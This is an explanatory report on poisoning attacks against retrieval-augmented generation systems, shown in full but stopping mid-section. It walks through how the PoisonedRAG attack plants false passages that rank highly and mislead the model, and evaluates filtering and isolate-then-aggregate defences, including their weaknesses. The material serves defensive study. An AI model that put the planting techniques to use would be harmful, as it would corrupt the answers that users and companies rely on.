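# Filtering and sanitising retrieved evidence in RAG systems, and why it does not protect a context built from earlier answers

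## How a RAG system answers, and how false text gets into it

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method in which a language model reads passages from an external collection before it answers a question. A team at Facebook AI Research introduced it in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). Companies now use RAG to give a model text that its training did not include, such as product manuals, internal policies or this week's news. A RAG system consists of the model, the collection and the software that searches the collection. The system's answers depend on the collection, so anyone who can add text to it can steer them.

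Defenders usually act between the search and the answer. They remove passages that look suspicious, have the model answer from each passage separately, or rewrite the passages before the model reads them. Each of these defences handles one set of passages for one question. But some systems store their answers and later read them as evidence, so the text that needs protecting changes with every answer the system accepts.

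For example, an appliance maker's help desk runs a RAG system that reads five passages from its manuals, warranty terms and support pages for each question. A customer asks how long the warranty on an appliance lasts. Four of the passages come from genuine documents and give the correct answer, two years. An attacker planted the fifth, which gives five years.

### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the documents into passages, because a whole manual is too long and too varied to compare with one question. Passages that are too long bury the relevant point, and ones that are too short break up the meaning, as the survey *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) used 2.68 million Wikipedia passages of about 100 words each, a common length in research. An embedding model then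 turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that are close together.

When a question $q$ arrives, the retriever (the searching part of the system) turns it into a vector too, and scores every passage $d_i$ by how close the two vectors are:

$$s_i = \mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(q), f_T(d_i))$$

Here $f_Q$ encodes questions and $f_T$ encodes passages; in some systems they are the same model. $\mathrm{Sim}$ is usually the dot product of the two vectors or the cosine of the angle between them. The system sorts the passages by score and keeps the $k$ highest, called the top-k. Some systems first fetch a longer list and use a second, slower model, called a reranker, to improve its order before cutting it to $k$.

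In the last step, generation, the system puts the question and the top-k passages into one prompt, with an instruction to answer from those passages, and the language model writes the answer. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write the answer as $y = F(q, R(q, D), P)$, where $q$ is the question, $D$ the collection, $R(q, D)$ the top-k passages (at the help desk, $k$ is 5), $P$ the instruction and $F$ the model. The collection affects the answer only through the $k$ passages that the retriever returns. An attacker therefore has to get a passage into those $k$, and a defender can hope to protect the answer by checking only those $k$.

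### Why a high score does not mean a true passage

The retriever's score measures how close a passage is in meaning to the question, which is a proxy for relevance and doesn't measure truth. Developers train retrievers on questions paired with passages that answer them, so that matching pairs score high and unrelated text scores low. A sentence that gives the warranty as five years is as relevant to a question about the warranty as one that gives two, even though they can't both be correct.

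*Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) measured how much this matters by comparing 12 retrievers and rerankers with the general language models they were built from. Each model was given the opening of a text and had to pick the correct continuation from four, where the other three each had a single wrong detail. The general models were right 60–70% of the time, while the retrievers typically managed 25–35%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With 1,000 candidates instead of four, the best retriever fell from 33.3% to 26.6%. This task is unusually hard for a retriever, since ordinary search rarely has to choose between sentences that differ in one word, but the warranty question requires exactly that. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes the same difficulty in storage, where similarity may not be able to distinguish between many near-identical facts in one region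 of the vector space.

Two papers from November 2026 suggest that the score is unreliable even as a measure of relevance. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested eight retrievers and found that they rank a passage higher when it contains an answer the retriever's own model already rates as likely, even if the passage states the wrong relation between the things it mentions. So if a retriever rates five years as the likelier length for a warranty, the planted passage may rank higher for that reason alone. Gupta (2026), in *NONSENSE*, showed that strings with no coherent meaning frequently outscore the best relevant passage, across seven datasets and five retrievers. A place in the top-k is therefore weak evidence that a passage is relevant and almost no evidence that it is true.

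### What the attacker can do

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) set out the threat model that Korn and others later adopted. The attacker picks a target question and a false answer to it, and can add a few passages to the collection. The attacker cannot read the rest of the collection, query the language model or alter it. The paper considers both an attacker who knows the retriever's internal parameters and one who has no access to the retriever. A poisoned passage is one the attacker plants so that the retriever returns it and the model gives the false answer.

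If the collection comes from the web, an attacker can gain write access by editing a Wikipedia page or putting up a site. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that 6.5% of Wikipedia documents are open to malicious editing. For company systems, Korn points to shared wikis, document repositories and upstream data sources as ways in, and an employee may already have all the access the attack needs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that planted text can persist across questions and sessions without the attacker ever touching the model or the prompt that the user sees.

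Prompt injection, a related attack, hides instructions to the model inside retrieved text. In this report, a poisoned passage is one that presents a false statement as ordinary evidence. It contains no instructions, so a filter has less to detect.

The same failure can occur without an attacker. Suppose the appliance maker cut its warranty from five years to two last spring and left the old page in the collection. The help desk again has four passages against one. Korn included a plainly written contradicting passage in the experiments partly as a proxy for the outdated entries and conflicting policy versions that companies already have.

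Research on this point of entry covers attacks much more than defences. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 of the 64 attack papers describe attacks that begin by planting content before retrieval. Only 4 of the 56 defence papers describe defences that act mainly at this point, either by controlling what the collection contains or by keeping provenance, a record of where each piece of text came from. Most of the other defences act only after retrieval.

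### PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues presented their attack at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025, more than a year after first releasing it, and it remains the standard test for defences. Their main idea was that a poisoned passage must meet two conditions: it must rank among the top-k passages for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the model must give the attacker's answer with that passage in its context (the generation condition).

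False text must meet both conditions to work reliably. On Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries with Wikipedia passages, text that met only the retrieval condition reached the model essentially every time but produced the attacker's answer on only 3% of questions. Text written only for the generation condition produced that answer on 69% of questions, but the retriever returned it only about half the time. Text that met both conditions succeeded on 97%.

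Planting about five passages per question made the system give the attacker's chosen false answer roughly 90% of the time, in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. With PaLM 2, then a leading Google model, the attack succeeded on 97% of questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA (questions that need more than one article) and 91% from MS-MARCO (web search queries). These rates were higher than the same system's accuracy without an attack, which was 70%, 80% and 83%. The attack was also hard to notice, because at most 0.4% of the answers changed when Zou and colleagues asked the poisoned system 1,000 other questions. It kept most of its success rate against the simple filters they tried.

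There is a catch in the set-up, though. The system retrieved five passages and the attacker planted five, so nearly everything the model read was false. As Korn objects, this tests whether a model goes along with its evidence, and says little about how it handles conflicting evidence. Zou and colleagues supply the missing figures themselves. They fixed the number of retrieved passages at five and varied how many of them were poisoned, here for the attacker without access to the retriever:

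| Poisoned passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The first row matches the help desk's situation. With one false passage and four others, the attack succeeded about half the time, which is far below 90% but still a bad result for a system with so much other text. Retrieving more passages helped only partly. With 50 passages, about five of them poisoned, the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions.

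PaLM 2 is an old model, and later tests give mixed results. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested the PoisonedRAG passages on Llama-3-8B with $k = 5$. One planted passage per question succeeded on 60% of HotpotQA questions and 64% of Natural Questions; five succeeded on 96% and 92%. They reran the successful cases with one poisoned passage at a time, and a single passage was enough in nearly all of them. The extra passages seem to work mainly by pushing genuine text out of the top-$k$.

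Stronger models resist better in some set-ups. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, put five poisoned passages among ten and measured attack success rates of 23–40% for GPT-4o across three datasets, against 77–87% for the older Llama-2-13B. But when Korn used a more persuasive attack, one planted passage among ten misled GPT-5-mini on 81.9% of the Natural Questions items that it otherwise answered correctly. In a different design, where the same model works through a larger body of text piece by piece, the attack succeeded on 24.4%. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports rates from 46.7% for GPT-5.3 to 93.3% for Llama 4, but its attack is different and needs two documents, so these figures are not comparable with the others. A newer model may lower the risk, but this evidence gives no grounds for relying on it to remove the risk.

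### How researchers keep score

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. Its denominator varies between papers. Jiao and colleagues count every targeted question, even if the retriever never returned a poisoned passage for it. Korn counts only questions that the system gets right when the collection is clean.

The count of successful attacks can overstate how often the model endorses the false answer, because most studies count a success whenever the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the output. An answer such as "one source gives five years, but the warranty terms say two" would count as a success. Zou and colleagues checked this by hand and found gaps of at most eight percentage points, but almost all the evidence in their test was false, so the model had little basis for disputing it. The gap was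 wider with one planted passage in Dahal and Xiong's HotpotQA test. There, 60 of 100 undefended answers contained the attacker's answer, but a second model, acting as judge, found that only 35 endorsed it and was unsure about 9. The attacker's answer also appeared in 17 of 100 answers when nobody had planted anything.

A system can have a low attack success rate without being useful. A help desk that replies "I don't know" to every question has a rate of zero. Evaluating a defence therefore also requires measuring accuracy without attack, the share of questions the system answers correctly when the collection is clean. For defences that discard passages, another measure is the share of good passages wrongly removed, which Jiao and colleagues call the clean filtering rate. If the help desk's filter removes the planted passage and one of the four genuine ones, its clean filtering rate is 25%.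 The loss does no harm here, because the three remaining genuine passages still give the answer, two years. It would matter a great deal if only one document in the collection could answer the question.

### How an answer comes back as evidence

So far the collection has changed only when someone outside the system added to it. Many systems also feed themselves. Suppose the help desk's model answers "five years" and the answer passes whatever checks the system applies. It is now an accepted answer, one that the system may reuse, and it can return as evidence in four ways:

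- Through the conversation history. The earlier answer stays in the prompt while the customer asks follow-up questions, so the model reads "five years" again when the customer asks whether a repair in year three is free.
- Through an answer cache, which stores questions with their answers to save time and money. When another customer asks something similar, the system fetches the stored answer and either repeats it or gives it to the model as context.
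- Through write-back, where the system saves the accepted answer into the document collection. The retriever can then return it like any other passage, next to the manuals.
- Through agent memory, the notes that an AI agent keeps from one task to the next and searches later. Xu and colleagues count such memory among the stores that a RAG system retrieves from, and Mu and colleagues describe the merging of memory with RAG as a main direction of development.

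In each case, the system's earlier answer becomes a second source of the false figure and can contribute to another wrong answer.

A system with a fixed collection and no memory has none of these routes. If the help desk saves nothing between questions, the hundredth customer to ask about the warranty gets an answer from the same five passages as the first.

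## Removing suspicious passages after retrieval

A retrieval-time filter removes suspicious passages, or reduces their weight, before the model answers. At the help desk, the filter must pick out the planted passage from the five retrieved. It has no independent record of how long the warranty lasts, so it relies on indirect signs of tampering. Some filters score each passage on its own, for odd wording or an unusually strong influence on the answer. Others compare the passages with one another, or with what the model learned in training. Genuine passages can show the same signs, so filters also remove good evidence.

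### Four simple defences

Zou and colleagues tested four simple defences against PoisonedRAG, and none of them came close to stopping it.

Perplexity filtering targets unnatural text. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so garbled text scores high and fluent text scores low. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, compute it for a passage $R$ of $|R|$ words as

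$$f(R) = -\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i} \log p(r_i \mid r_{0:i-1})$$

where $p(r_i \mid r_{0:i-1})$ is the probability that the model gives to word $r_i$ after reading the words before it. (The usual definition takes the exponential of this quantity, which leaves the ranking unchanged.) The filter removes passages that score above a threshold.

Zou and colleagues found that the perplexity of poisoned passages was not statistically higher than that of clean ones. A language model had written the false text, and text from these models is often more fluent than an ordinary web page. Any threshold that caught nearly all the poisoned passages also removed a large share of the clean ones. When Cheng and colleagues ran a perplexity filter against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, it removed 70% of the clean passages and missed 41% of the poisoned ones.

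Paraphrasing uses a model to reword the question before the search, so that a passage written for the original wording might drop out of the top-k. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each question in five ways. Attack success fell only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. The planted passage still ranks high because a good embedding model places questions with the same meaning close together, such as "How long is the warranty?" and "For how many years does the maker cover repairs?"

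Duplicate removal computes a fingerprint of each text and deletes texts whose fingerprints match. It did not change the attack success rate on any of the three datasets, because each poisoned passage was worded differently and even a one-character difference changes the fingerprint.

The last defence, knowledge expansion, retrieves more passages to dilute the false ones. As the previous section noted, the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions at $k = 50$. Extra passages help only if they address the question, but Cheng and colleagues found that most of their test questions had at most five relevant clean passages in the collection. At the help desk, passages 6 to 50 might cover spare parts and delivery times, which would make the prompt longer and more expensive without contradicting the planted figure.

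Cheng and colleagues' system, RAGuard, combines expansion with a finer perplexity test. (An unrelated system from July 2026, described below, has the same name.) Their system retrieves 15 passages instead of five and splits each one in two, because a planted passage often reads unevenly. It removes a passage if the two halves differ unusually in perplexity, if either half has unusually high perplexity, or if the passage is unusually similar to the question. "Unusually" means in the most extreme 2.5% of a random sample of 1,000 passages from the collection. Against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, it missed 3.8% of the poisoned passages and wrongly removed 2.8% of the clean ones. On HotpotQA, it missed 5.9% and wrongly removed 9.9%.

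These results are very good, but they call for some caution. Taken literally, the similarity rule would remove nearly all 15 retrieved passages, since the retriever chose them for being more similar to the question than almost all of the collection. The experiments presumably used some other reference point for similarity. The system answered 99.9% of the Natural Questions items correctly under attack, whereas Zou and colleagues measured 70% for PaLM 2 with no attack, so the two groups probably scored answers differently. Cheng and colleagues also prove a lower bound on accuracy, but with five passages it never exceeds about 3%.

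### Measuring influence through attention

*Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter based on the idea that a planted passage can read well and still stand out by its effect on the answer. Suppose nine of ten passages support the correct answer and one supports a false answer. If the model gives the false answer, that one passage outweighed the other nine, so it must have influenced the model far more than any of them did. A defender who can measure each passage's influence can then find it.

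Their measure is attention. As a language model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes weights over the text it has already read, and these weights govern how much each earlier token contributes. Choudhary and colleagues average the weights over all parts of the model, which gives a matrix $A$ whose entry $A[i,j]$ is the attention that token $i$ of the answer pays to token $j$ of the prompt. The score of a passage $z_t$ is

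$$\mathrm{Score}_\alpha(z_t, A) = \sum_{i=1}^{l}\ \sum_{x_j \in \mathrm{Top}_\alpha(z_t)} A[i,j]$$

where $l$ is the length of the answer and $\mathrm{Top}_\alpha(z_t)$ contains the $\alpha$ tokens of the passage that receive the most attention. Counting only a fixed number of tokens prevents long passages from scoring high merely because they are long. Choudhary and colleagues try $\alpha = 5$, $\alpha = 10$ and all tokens. They then divide by the total over the $k$ retrieved passages, $z^{(k)}$, to get the normalised passage attention score:

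$$\mathrm{NormScore}_\alpha(z_t, z^{(k)}, A) = \frac{\mathrm{Score}_\alpha(z_t, A)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{Score}_\alpha(z_i, A)}$$

As percentages, the normalised scores add up to 100, so ten equally influential passages would get 10 each.

The Attention-Variance Filter works as follows:

1. The model answers from all the passages, and the system sorts them by score. Sorting reduces a distortion in the scores, because models pay slightly more attention to text near the end of the prompt.
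2. The model answers again, and the system computes the variance of the normalised scores.
3. If the variance is at or below a threshold $\delta$, the filter stops.
4. Otherwise it removes the passage with the highest score and returns to step 2, unless it has already removed as many passages as the defender allows.

Choudhary and colleagues set the threshold at $\delta = 26.2$, the average variance plus one standard deviation for clean passages from RealtimeQA, a dataset of questions about recent news. If one of ten passages scores $x$ and the other nine share the rest equally, the variance is $(x-10)^2/9$, which exceeds 26.2 when $x$ is above about 25. A single passage therefore has to receive about two and a half times its equal share of attention before the filter removes it.

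Choudhary and colleagues first tested whether the signal exists by giving a detector a clean and a poisoned set of passages for the same question and having it pick the set with the higher variance. For attacks that had succeeded, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then tested the full filter with one planted passage among ten, on 100 questions per dataset. With GPT-4o on RealtimeQA, the version that counts all tokens cut the success of PoisonedRAG from 26.6% to 9.2% and raised accuracy under attack from 55.6% to 61.4%. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded on only 5.2% of questions without the filter, and the filter cut this to 1.6%. With a small DeepSeek-R1 model and $\alpha = 5$, however, attack success on RealtimeQA rose from 17.0% to 20.3%.

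Some filters are limited by their need for access to a model's internals. OpenAI does not expose GPT-4o's attention weights, so Choudhary and colleagues ran the same text through a smaller open model, Mistral-7B, and used its attention weights instead. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) raises the same problem for detectors that use a model's internal activations, and proposes two filters, FilterRAG and ML-FilterRAG, that work without this access.

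The more serious limits come from the assumptions Choudhary and colleagues make. They assume that the attacker controls fewer than half of the retrieved passages, since several planted passages would share the attention and lower the variance. They also assume that at least two genuine passages support the correct answer and that the other genuine passages do not contradict it. Without this second assumption, a high score isn't evidence that a passage is false. If only one passage states the warranty length, the model has to take the answer from it, and it stands out just as a planted passage would. This may happen often. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that roughly 70% of retrieved documents do not directly contain the answer, which would leave one or two useful passages out of five.

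Choudhary and colleagues add that attention is only a proxy for influence and does not show what caused the answer. Even if every successful attack leaves some trace, finding it could in principle be computationally infeasible. In tests described in a later section, attackers who optimised against the filter reached success rates of up to 35%.

### Answering again without each passage

A more direct way to measure a passage's influence is to take it away and see what changes. This is the main idea of the second RAGuard, which Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, released in July 2026. The model first answers question $q$ from the full set $C$ of retrieved passages, giving the answer $y^{\text{all}}$. It then answers once more for each passage $d_i$ with that passage left out, giving $y^{-i}$. The system compares the answers in two ways:

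$$s_i = \cos\big(h(y^{\text{all}}), h(y^{-i})\big), \qquad \Delta H_i = H(q, C) - H(q, C \setminus \{d_i\})$$

Here $h$ turns an answer into a vector, so $s_i$ is close to 1 if the two answers mean much the same. $H$ is the model's uncertainty (entropy) as it writes the answer, so $\Delta H_i$ is positive if the model becomes more certain without the passage. The suspicion score combines them:

$$A_i = (1 - s_i) + \lambda\,[\Delta H_i]_+$$

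where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The system removes the passage with the highest score.

Suppose the help desk's model answers "five years" when given all five passages. Leaving out any one of the genuine passages doesn't change the answer, but leaving out the planted passage changes it to "two years", so the planted passage gets the highest score. This method requires $k+1$ answers per question, six at the help desk, although a system that runs its own model can generate them in parallel. It needs the probabilities that the model assigned to its words, but not the attention weights.

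Kumar and colleagues tested the check on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini and $k = 5$, and it reduced the attack success rate to zero in every condition. But the attack was weak even without a defence, succeeding on only 2.9–10.1% of questions, depending on the share of poisoned text in the collection. In the previous section's tests, one PoisonedRAG passage among five succeeded about half the time. Some conditions had as few as 33 questions open to attack, and zero successes in 33 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. Kumar and colleagues did not test the check on PoisonedRAG and list doing so as a priority for further work.

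They also identify an attack that the check cannot detect. If two planted passages both give five years, removing either one leaves the other in place, so the answer does not change and neither gets a high score. Removing passages one after another might help, but they had not yet measured it. The check is also weak when the true and false answers differ by a single figure, as "two years" and "five years" do in the warranty question, because their vectors may be so close that $s_i$ barely falls.

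Kumar and colleagues argue that their score distinguishes a planted passage from an important genuine one, because only the planted passage makes the model less certain. That argument applies at most to the second term of the score. The first term rises whenever leaving out a passage changes the answer, whether the passage is planted or genuine, and they report no experiment that tests the two terms separately. They do acknowledge that the check can remove a genuine passage that contains a unique fact.

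RAGuard also has a retriever retrained to rank poisoned text lower, which had mixed results on its own. Compared with the ordinary retriever, it cut attack success from 10.1% to 7.2% in the test with 10% poisoning but raised it from 6.1% to 9.1% in the test with 5%.

### Grouping passages and consulting the model's own knowledge

Several planted passages that agree weaken both influence measures. Filters that compare passages treat this agreement as the sign of an attack. Passages written to support the same false answer to the same question tend to be very similar, so their vectors form a tight cluster.

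TrustRAG, a system by Zhou and colleagues, sorts the retrieved passages into two groups with K-means, an algorithm that assigns each passage to the nearer of two group centres and moves the centres until the groups are stable. It then removes the group that looks planted. K-means returns two groups even if every passage is genuine, so TrustRAG also calculates ROUGE-L, a score of how many words the passages in a group share in the same order. Planted passages overlap heavily with each other and much less with genuine text, so if a group contains one planted and one genuine passage, the overlap is low and TrustRAG keeps both.

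Against a single planted passage, this clustering stage therefore removes little by design, and a later stage has to deal with it. The model writes down what it knows about the question without looking at the passages. It then sorts this text and the passages into consistent statements, discards what seems malicious or irrelevant, and answers from whichever source it judges more reliable. The table gives results for Mistral-Nemo-12B with one PoisonedRAG passage per question, as accuracy followed by attack success:

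| Set-up | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, no retrieval | 57% / – | 70% / – | 70% / – |
| RAG, no defence | 28% / 68% | 42% / 51% | 52% / 43% |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 38% / 54% | 46% / 40% | 50% / 44% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 74% / 13% | 67% / 11% | 84% / 12% |

The defence relies mostly on what the model learned in training. On Natural Questions, the defended system under attack was slightly less accurate than the model with no retrieval, 67% against 70%. These benchmarks ask about public facts that models often learn in training, whereas companies use RAG largely for facts that models have not learned. The help desk's model may have learned nothing about the warranty. If the maker cut the warranty from five years to two after the model's training ended, the model may even have learned the old figure, making it more likely to give the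 planted passage's answer.

RAGDefender, which Kim, Lee and Koo (2025) present in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, makes no use of the model's knowledge and no extra model calls. It first estimates how many passages are adversarial and then decides which ones. For questions that a single passage can answer, it sorts the passages into two clusters and picks the five most distinctive words in the retrieved set. It then counts the passages that contain more than half of those words, $N_{\text{TF-IDF}}$. With $n$ retrieved passages, of which $n_{\min}$ are in the smaller cluster, the estimate is

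$$N_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} n_{\min} & \text{if } N_{\text{TF-IDF}} \le n/2 \\ n - n_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If most passages share the same key words, RAGDefender treats the larger cluster as planted by the attacker. For questions that need several passages, it instead counts the passages that are more similar to the rest than is typical for the set. It then finds the most similar pairs of passages and ranks each passage by how often it appears in those pairs and how similar the pairs are. Finally, it removes the top $N_{\text{adv}}$ passages.

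On Natural Questions, RAGDefender cut attack success with Gemini from 89% to 2%, even with four times as many poisoned passages as clean ones. It took about 0.8 seconds per question and used no graphics processor. The results depended on the rest of the system, though. When Kim and colleagues added it to BlendedRAG, which mixes keyword and vector search, and planted six times as many poisoned passages as clean ones, attack success fell only from 89% to 62% on Natural Questions and from 87% to 78% on MS-MARCO. In SELF-RAG, where the model critiques its own retrieval, attack success fell from 73% to 5% on Natural Questions.

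In all of these tests, at least half of the passages were poisoned. The help desk has only one planted passage among five, and there the formulas can go wrong. Suppose the clustering step correctly separates it from the four genuine ones, so that $n_{\min} = 1$. The genuine passages all discuss the same warranty, so most of the set may well share the key words. The estimate is then $5 - 1 = 4$, and RAGDefender removes the four passages that are most alike, which are probably the genuine ones. If most of the set does not share the key words, the estimate is 1, and RAGDefender removes one passage from the most similar pair, again probably a genuine one. The smaller cluster always contains at least one passage, so this version also removes at least one passage from every clean set.

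In *SeCon-RAG*, Si, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce such losses by removing a passage only if two filters both flagged it. The first flags passages that sit too close to the centre of a cluster. For the second, a language model identifies a passage's purpose, its entities and the relations between them, and turns these into a small graph. It then compares this graph with graphs from ten hand-verified documents per dataset. In the paper's examples, genuine passages gave well-connected graphs, while poisoned ones gave sparse or broken graphs. Before answering, the model checks each remaining passage for consistency with the question, the other passages and its own knowledge.

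With Mistral-12B and a 20% poisoning rate, attacks on HotpotQA succeeded 4.5% of the time against SeCon-RAG, 14.5% against TrustRAG and 58.0% with no defence. The gap was smaller on Natural Questions, where the rate was 10.2% for SeCon-RAG and 13.6% for TrustRAG. The consistency check again mattered most. At the 100% poisoning rate on HotpotQA, removing the two filters raised attack success from 8% to 25%, while removing the consistency check raised it to 56%.

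SeCon-RAG also improved accuracy when there was no attack, for example from 84% to 98% on MS-MARCO with Mistral-12B. Its extra steps evidently help the model answer in ways unrelated to poisoning, so it is hard to say how much of its accuracy under attack comes from filtering. It is slower than TrustRAG, taking 1.06 minutes per batch in one test compared with 0.67. The graph comparison may also do little against text that wasn't written as an attack. An out-of-date warranty page, for example, is as coherent as the current one.

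### The Tri-Layer Sieve

Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combined several of these signals in September 2026. Their Tri-Layer Sieve has three layers:

- **Clustering.** A second embedding model, different from the retriever's, turns the passages into new vectors. K-means sorts them into three groups, and the Sieve keeps the largest.
- **Wording.** The Sieve removes passages whose first 20 tokens overlap heavily with the question.
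- **Consistency.** A language model judges each passage against what it already believes about the question. The Sieve removes only clear contradictions and keeps any passage that the model cannot judge.

By default, the consistency layer runs only when the other two disagree. The main test used 100 questions per dataset, 50 retrieved passages, five planted passages per question and GPT-3.5-turbo. The table again gives accuracy followed by attack success:

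| Set-up | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76% / – | 74% / – | 82% / – |
| Attack, no defence | 33% / 67% | 13% / 87% | 32% / 64% |
| Tri-Layer Sieve | 74% / 3% | 58% / 14% | 76% / 4% |
| TrustRAG, without its knowledge check | 74% / 2% | 57% / 11% | 60% / 20% |

The Sieve restored accuracy on Natural Questions almost to its level without an attack, but accuracy on HotpotQA remained 16 points below that level. It clearly outperformed TrustRAG only on MS-MARCO. Bin Munir and colleagues describe it as competitive with earlier defences and do not claim that it dominates them.

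In their tests of single layers, the wording layer gave the most protection. On Natural Questions, it cut attack success from 67% to 4% on its own, in about 8 milliseconds per question. Clustering alone cut it to 33%, and the consistency layer alone had no effect. Using a second embedding model, a central part of the design, made no measurable difference. The headline result therefore depends largely on how closely the standard PoisonedRAG passages match the wording of the question. Against passages tuned to the retriever's internal parameters, the wording layer did almost nothing, and the best combination of layers left attack success at 27.8%. An attacker who knows about the wording layer can easily avoid it, as a later section explains.

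Adding layers did not always help. Attack success on Natural Questions was 3% with only the clustering and wording layers but 9% with all three layers always on, because the consistency layer sometimes removed genuine passages whose phrasing differed from the model's predictions. On HotpotQA, the rate rose from 12% to 31%.

The Sieve also failed when the system retrieved only five passages. Attacks then succeeded 85–93% of the time, compared with 3–4% when it retrieved ten or more. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute the failure to unreliable clustering on so few passages. But five planted passages can also fill all five places, and then no filter could recover the answer.

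In a small experiment relevant to the help desk, Bin Munir and colleagues asked ten questions about events after the model's training ended. The consistency layer abstained on all ten and removed none of the 50 clean passages, while the other layers removed all 30 planted ones. When the model's training doesn't cover the subject, the consistency layer does no harm but gives no protection.

### The cost in good evidence

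Most of these papers report how often the attack fails and how often the answer is right, but not how many good passages the filter removes. Cheng and colleagues measured this for TrustRAG. On Natural Questions, its false-positive rate (the clean filtering rate) was 20.5% with no attack and 51.6–56.3% under four kinds of attack. The rates were higher on MS-MARCO, at 47.2% without an attack and 64–67% with one, and on HotpotQA, at 33.1% and 67–74%. TrustRAG missed only 5.9% of the planted PoisonedRAG passages on Natural Questions, but the system's accuracy there fell from 74.2% without an attack to 56.2% with one.

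Cheng and colleagues compared TrustRAG with their own RAGuard, and other tests have given TrustRAG better results. Bin Munir and colleagues measured 74% accuracy for TrustRAG under attack on the same dataset, but they retrieved 50 passages, so the system could lose many and still have enough.

The Sieve removes a lot of good text too. In a test on Natural Questions with reworded planted passages, its clustering layer removed an average of 17 of the 50 passages per question. Only about two and a half of those were planted, so it discarded roughly a third of the genuine evidence. The Attention-Variance Filter lowered accuracy on clean collections by an average of 4–6 points. Kumar and colleagues instead measured how often the passage with the correct answer stays among the five. With their retrained retriever and a collection in which 30% of the examples were poisoned, the leave-one-out check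 lowered this rate from 31.8% to 27.4%.

If only one document states the correct warranty length, a filter with a false-positive rate of 55% would remove it more often than not. Without that document, the help desk's model would have to decline to answer, guess or repeat the planted figure.

Some of these losses are also systematic. Suppose the maker has just cut the warranty to two years and updated one page, while four old pages still list five years. If the model follows the updated page, that page has outweighed four others, so both influence measures would mark it as suspicious. A clustering filter that keeps the largest group would keep the four old pages. Either approach would remove the only correct passage, even with no attacker involved.

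The table below summarises the filters. The extra calls are calls to the model that writes the answer, or to one like it.

| Filter | Signal | Extra model calls per question | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Unnatural wording | None; a small model scores each passage | False text reads worse than genuine text |
| Paraphrasing | None; rewords the question | One | Planted text ranks high only for the original wording |
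| Duplicate removal | Identical text | None | The attacker plants exact copies |
| Knowledge expansion | None; dilutes false text | None, but a longer prompt | The collection holds more relevant genuine passages |
| RAGuard of Cheng and colleagues | Uneven or high perplexity; similarity to the question | None; a small model scores each half | Planted text reads unevenly or matches the question too well |
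| Attention-Variance Filter | Share of the model's attention | Up to two, with ten passages and one removal | Planted passages are a minority, and at least two genuine ones give the answer |
| RAGuard of Kumar and colleagues | Change in the answer when a passage is absent | $k$ | No two planted passages support each other |
| TrustRAG | Tight clusters; conflict with the model's knowledge | About two | Planted passages resemble each other, or the model already knows the answer |
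| RAGDefender | Similarity between passages; shared key words | None | Planted passages are more alike than genuine ones |
| SeCon-RAG | Tight clusters and weak structure together; conflicts | Several per passage | Ten verified documents represent genuine text, and the model knows the subject |
| Tri-Layer Sieve | Minority clusters; overlap with the question; conflict with the model's knowledge | None for two layers; at least one per remaining passage for the third | Genuine text forms the largest group, and planted text repeats the question or contradicts what the model knows |

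## Answering from each passage separately and combining the answers

Instead of trying to identify the planted passage, a system can limit how much any one passage contributes to the answer. An ordinary RAG system puts all five warranty passages into one prompt, so the planted one can change how the model reads the other four. If the model answers from each passage in a separate call, the planted passage can corrupt only its own answer. The help desk then gets "two years" four times and "five years" once. (Having several models vote on one shared set of passages is a different idea, because every voter reads the planted text.)

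Xiang, Wu and colleagues call this approach isolate-then-aggregate in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024). Their system, RobustRAG, splits the retrieved passages into groups (one passage each by default), answers from each group separately, and combines the answers. It has a robustness certificate, a proof that the answer cannot change if at most a stated number of retrieved passages are corrupted.

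### The certificate for a plain vote

Suppose that without an attack the help desk retrieves five genuine passages, and each one gives "two years". Count each answer as one vote. Let $v_1$ be the votes for the leading answer, $v_2$ the votes for the runner-up, and $M = v_1 - v_2$ the margin. If an attacker replaces one passage, the leader can lose one vote and the runner-up can gain one, so the margin falls by at most two. After $r$ replacements,

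$$M_r \ge M - 2r$$

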